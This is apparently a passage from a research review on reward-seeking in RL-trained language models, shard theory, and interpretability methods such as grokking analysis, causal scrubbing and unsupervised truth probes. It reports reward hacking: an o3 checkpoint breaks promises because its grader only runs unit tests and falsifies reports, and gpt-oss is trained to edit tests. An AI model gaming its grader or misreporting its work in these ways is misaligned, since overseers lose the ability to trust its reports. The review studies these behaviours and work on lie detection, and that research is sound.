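| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
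| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its grader only runs unit tests, made the promise and broke it.

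Rewarding a model for cheating made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used RL to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks where it learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the trained model shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In the same comparison on Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

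These results weaken Turner's claim that trained agents will not put reward first. When the late o3 checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty but that leadership wanted the task finished, it kept the promise 91% of the time, which comes close to choosing reward over the task. But the model could reasonably have chosen honesty anyway, and it never tried to influence the reward signal, so the result does not meet Turner's test. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. The results do not challenge Turner's account of what reward does in training. If RL made o3 care about its grader, it did so by strengthening computations about the grader.

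It is unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on the open model Olmo 3, before and after RL, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues had to make extensive changes to their documents and training before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean the setup was poor. Still, the evidence for an increase during a developer's own RL run comes from one run of one model.

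### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Any trait that tends to accompany high scores will spread during RL, whether or not it caused them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process obeys the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The part of that equation that describes selection is

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average w,

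where z measures the trait in an output, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability before rescaling. Suppose half of a model's outputs discuss the grader, with w = 1.2 for those and 0.8 for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 and the average w is 1, so the share rises from 50% to 60%. On language models, estimates from the equation closely tracked the changes that the researchers measured.

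Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers another mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. The post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If training covers a thousand kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets a thousandth of the practice, while the habit of working out what the grader checks can be practiced on all of them. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, using the example of an agent that learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets.

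In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be. It is an open question whether real training meets these assumptions, and ordinary skills such as arithmetic also carry over widely.

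### Shard theory

If reward strengthens whatever was active when it arrived, a mind trained by reward should end up with many separate motives. Pope and Turner develop this idea for people in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They assume that most of the brain starts out roughly random, learns to predict what it will sense next, and also learns from reward.

"The shard theory of human values" gives the example of a baby with a pouch of juice. Genes can hardly specify a desire for juice, because the concept doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain. But they can specify a simple circuit that releases reward when the tongue detects sugar. When the baby happens to drink some juice, the reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as reaching out when a pouch is in view. As the baby gets better at predicting its surroundings, this reflex develops into something that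 can influence plans, and the baby turns around for a pouch it remembers is behind it.

Pope and Turner call the result a juice shard. It favors plans that lead to juice rather than to reward. Other shards form around other experiences, such as the company of people, and each has the most influence in situations like those in which it formed. That would explain why someone who would jump into a pond to save a drowning child may never give money to save one abroad.

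The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that the theory leaves too little to genes. Twin studies find that differences in political attitudes, religiousness and many other values are substantially heritable, which seems odd if values grow out of each person's history of rewards. Defenders can reply that heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, not whether anyone is born with the trait. Genes that make one child more sensitive to praise would make some learned values heritable. This reply avoids outright contradiction, but the more that genes determine which experiences are rewarding, the less is left for *crude* rewards to explain.

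Another objection is that shards would not last in a capable agent. An agent with conflicting motives may pay to swap A for B, B for C and then C for A, ending up with what it had at the start and less money. A clever agent would notice this and settle on one consistent goal. But a consistent goal can have many parts, and shards able to influence plans could reach a compromise that preserves something of each. The shards best at planning might instead win out over the others. Neither side has shown which outcome to expect, and the question matters a great deal to anyone hoping to instill kindness in an AI.

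The general idea is still in use. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing language models in terms of computations that influence actions and can be activated by particular contexts. He quotes the trash-grabbing rule from Turner's robot as an example.

### Finding the search and changing its target

In *Just Retarget The Search* (2022), Wentworth expects training to produce a general search process that accepts a goal and returns a plan, because a system that solves many kinds of problem has to pursue many subgoals. He also expects a capable system to form concepts that people would recognize, because those concepts are useful for describing the world. Researchers could then find the search process and the concept of, for example, what the user intends, and make that concept the search's target, without having to write a perfect reward function.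 If the system's aims are instead spread across many shards, there may be no single target to replace.

In 2023 Turner and colleagues looked inside a small network trained with RL to guide a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked the cheese's position. They could often steer the mouse towards a chosen square by changing activations in these channels.

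So the network contained a concept that people recognize, and editing it gave partial control over where the mouse went. The network had several goals that depended on context, and it stored the cheese's position redundantly. This looks more like shards than like one search with one target. However, a network that only runs mazes has little need for the general search that Wentworth had in mind.

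Some networks learn to plan even though nobody designed them to. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports implicit planning in simple agents that forage for food. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, on a Sokoban network trained with model-free RL. For each square, they could predict which way the network would later move or push a box. When they edited the activations to represent a different route, the network followed it.

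Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in the same year. The network extends candidate paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones. This is recognizably a search, which supports half of Wentworth's first premise. The other half, that the search is general, has less support, because the network handles each box separately and each layer keeps its own version of the plan. Researchers can change the route, but they have not found a place to insert an arbitrary new goal.

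Evidence about concepts in large language models is more encouraging for Wentworth. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and that steering the model against this representation changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. A grader is a fairly abstract concept, but it is much easier to define than what a user intends. Weakening one influence on a model's behavior also falls well short of giving its planning a new target.

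## Three attempts to read a network's internals

To give a network's planning a new target, people would have to know how the network works and have a way to check that knowledge before relying on it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained network's weights and activations to work out which algorithm the network runs. In 2022 two researchers did this for one small network in unusual detail, and Redwood Research built a general test for such explanations. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to use a language model's activations to identify which statements are true, without explaining how the model computes this.

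### Addition on a circle

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) studied a network that adds whole numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap around at 113 as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, because 5 + 9 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues give the full analysis in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature version of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered correctly for all of these pairs but failed on the others, so it had only memorized the training data. After about 10,000 passes through that data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

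The algorithm behind the jump turns numbers into angles. For a modulus p and a whole number k (the frequency), the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p. The network computes the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b, then combines them with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. This gives it the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. It then scores each possible answer c by

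cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over several values of k.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On the clock face, with k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 9 scores 1 and its neighbors, 1 and 3, score cos 30° ≈ 0.87, a margin of only 0.13. Using k = 5 alone gives the same margin, but the closest wrong answers are 7 and 9. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the right answer 2, all four of those wrong answers 0, and the next-best answers, 0 and 4, a score of 1, so the margin grows to 1.

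With 113 numbers, a single frequency would leave a margin of about 0.0015. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of them from the output, performance got much worse. When they removed everything else, the network's loss (its average penalty for poor predictions) fell by 70%. Both results would be hard to explain if the network were doing something else.

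Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was already in place at each point in the training run. Their *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. Their *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Removing them barely changes the loss of a network that has memorized its answers, but raises it for one that calculates them.

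| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

So the network had learned the general method well before its answers improved. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, appears to cause the cleanup. It favors the general method because that method solves the task with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never generalized.

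The change was measurable inside the network thousands of passes before it affected the answers, which is encouraging for anyone worried about abilities that appear without warning. But the researchers had to understand the finished algorithm to know which frequencies to measure, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes grokking as the setting where progress measures have worked most completely.

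The survey also reports a successful prediction by Varma and colleagues, who explain grokking as competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one (a circuit is a part of a network that does a particular job). Memorizing needs more weight for each extra example, while generalizing needs the same amount for any number of examples. They therefore predicted that a network that had already generalized would go back to memorizing if its training data shrank far enough, and it did. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) lists several experiments that found grokking outside transformers, though some researchers had suspected it was peculiar to them.

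In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda valued the work mainly as proof that people can reverse-engineer a trained network at all. He thought others often overrated it. He wrote that real models are far more complicated, and that he and Lieberum did not fully understand some details of even this one.

### Swapping activations to test an explanation

Nanda and colleagues designed their checks for one network. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a procedure for testing almost any explanation, if it specifies which parts of the network matter and what information each carries.

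Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then measuring how much of the network's performance remains. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the explanation is that part A only computes whether the first number is above 3. A's activations for the input (5, 6, 7) should then work just as well when the input is (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. If the explanation gives part C no role, C's activations may come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network at once, choosing the replacements at random from those the explanation allows.

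Researchers had usually tested explanations by setting activations to zero or to their average. This can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which makes it hard to tell from the damage what the activations were for. Replacing them with activations from another real input keeps the values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current input.

Redwood's researchers tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. From earlier work, they believed that three of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) were mainly responsible for its answers. Two heads checked that the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of both kinds. The third checked that every opening bracket was closed later in the string. When the explanation also described how the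 first two heads got their information, the model kept 88% of its performance. It kept 84% with a similar description of the third head, and 72% with both descriptions. Each added detail permits more swaps, so the errors in an explanation add up.

The explanation captured something real, but how much depends heavily on the measure. The 72% can mislead because the zero point of its scale was the loss with randomly shuffled labels, which is enormous because this network is very confident and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. After all the swaps, the network's loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 it would get by giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced, which is the actual share of balanced strings. But the scrubbed network still classified 82% of the strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

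The other test concerned induction heads, a better-known finding by Anthropic researchers. These heads help a language model repeat sequences. If a text contains "Zanzibar", split into the tokens "Zan" and "zibar", and "Zan" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Zan" and raises the probability of "zibar". In the standard account, a head in one layer records at each position which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer compares the current token with those records and copies the token at the position whose record matches.

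*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* checks this account on a two-layer model. Feeding its two induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of that difference each of two explanations recovered.

| Part of the induction heads | Standard account | Refined account |
|---|---|---|
| Query (the current position's side of the match) | 51% | 97% |
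| Key (the earlier position's side) | 79% | 91% |
| Value (what the heads copy) | 90% | 97% |
| All three together | 35% | 86% |

The refined account lets the heads match up to three tokens in a row and includes several first-layer heads that the standard account omits. Redwood's researchers had asked some of the people who wrote about induction heads to guess the result for the standard account. Their guesses were roughly right, so apparently they had never thought that account was complete.

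### Why a good score is not proof

A wrong explanation can pass causal scrubbing. If the balanced strings in the data happened to be exactly the long ones, the test could not distinguish a length detector from a balance detector, because both explanations would permit the same swaps.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a network adds up lists of numbers but always gets a total 2 too high, and the last number in each list is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One false explanation is that the last number has no effect. To check this, the test replaces that number with the last number from another list. Half the time nothing changes and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time the error falls to 0, and a quarter of the time it rises to 4. The average is still 2, so the false explanation gets a perfect score, even though comparing the errors on individual lists would show that it is wrong.

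A closely related method would catch this mistake by comparing the network's output after a swap with the output the explanation predicts. Here the explanation predicts no change, but the total often changes by 2. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory for this method.

Better tests may not identify a single right explanation, because there may not be one. In networks trained on simple logic functions and small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation, several different circuits can reproduce the same behavior, and one circuit can fit several interpretations. This is worrying for safety because two explanations that give the same predictions on every test input can give different predictions on an unusual one.

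### Redwood gives up on interpretability

Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after it published causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later reviewed it on LessWrong and described its core contribution as negative results. He doubts that anyone has produced a really faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and he wishes Redwood had never tried. He was less sure in a comment he wrote a few months after the post appeared. He said then that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the percentages, and he could not say whether the existing explanations were nearly good enough or practically useless.

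Few people took up the method. Shlegeris suspects this is partly because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter pointed to several successful uses on tiny networks and reported that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well.

The numbers show that two explanations were incomplete, which alone doesn't justify abandoning the field. Four rounds of revision raised one of them from 35% to 86%. But the revised explanation is much harder to state than the original, even though the model has only two layers. If explanations grow this quickly with the size of the network, complete ones for frontier models are a long way off.

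Shlegeris recommends judging research on internals by whether it helps with a practical task, which partial explanations can do. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examines why language models with up to 7 billion weights still make mistakes with brackets. Many of their components push towards a prediction independently, and errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable components improved performance substantially, although nobody had explained the whole computation. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability findings often fail to generalize and that researchers still make causal claims their evidence does not support.

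### Looking for truth without labels

Detecting a model's lies may not require understanding its whole algorithm. It could be enough to know whether the model represents a statement as true while it outputs the opposite. A probe for this can be trained on statements that people have labeled true or false, but that requires people to know the answers, and the probe may learn what people believe instead of what the model represents as true.

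Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without any such labels. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activations for both versions and subtracted the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, to remove the effect of the word itself. The probe then converted what was left into two probabilities, p that the "Yes" version is true and q that the "No" version is true. Training minimized

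(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and the first term of the loss penalizes any departure from this. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives a statement p = 0.9 and its negation q = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss stays the same when p and q are swapped, so it cannot determine which of the two groups of statements is true. The evaluation used the assignment that gave the higher accuracy.

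The label-free probe was tested on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of those questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. The label-free probe was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as asking directly.

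A more relevant test put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of the models handled this well, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the model still represented correct answers internally when its output was wrong. However, Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop. They did not test the method on deliberate deception, because they knew of no suitable test.

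In a companion post, Burns wrote that such a probe might also find other features that resemble truth. He hoped there would be few enough of these for researchers to list them all and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge.

### What else satisfies the formula

Nothing in the loss refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions. For example, its loss is zero if it outputs p = 1 and q = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and p = 0 and q = 1 for all others.

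The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, the model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than chance. Many probes had learned to detect the added word instead, some with 100% accuracy.

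Real data rarely contains anything so artificial, so they next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes mostly reported what Alice thought of the film. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice correctly answering questions about a text's topic, except that she always got companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

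The researchers warn that the probes in the film experiment may not track Alice's beliefs. They could instead detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. That would still be a problem for the method, because the probes would have learned something other than whether the review was favorable.

The loss may not be responsible for the method's success. Burns and colleagues also tried a standard technique that ignores the loss and finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most. Its accuracy was 70.1%, barely below the probe's 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods tend to make the same predictions. The success seems to come mostly from comparing each statement with its negation, which picks out whichever difference between them is most prominent.

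If a base model simulates characters, as janus argued, then Burns's hope of a short list looks too optimistic. To continue a text by a conspiracy theorist, a model has to track what that person believes, and those beliefs are also consistent across statements and their negations. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. More consistency rules would not help much, because a well-simulated character is consistent too.

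This criticism concerns how to find the truth in a model's activations, and it doesn't show that the truth is missing from them. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments. The probes that read the Sokoban network's plans also had correct labels, since researchers could watch where each box went. With a model that knows more than its developers, nobody could supply such labels for the questions that matter most.

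Researchers now have benchmarks for lies that models tell under pressure, including the one Anthropic's automated researchers worked on, and could use them to train and test a probe. The Alice experiments suggest also changing the scenario while keeping the lie, because a probe that had learned only to recognize pressure would score just as well on the original benchmark as one that recognized lies.
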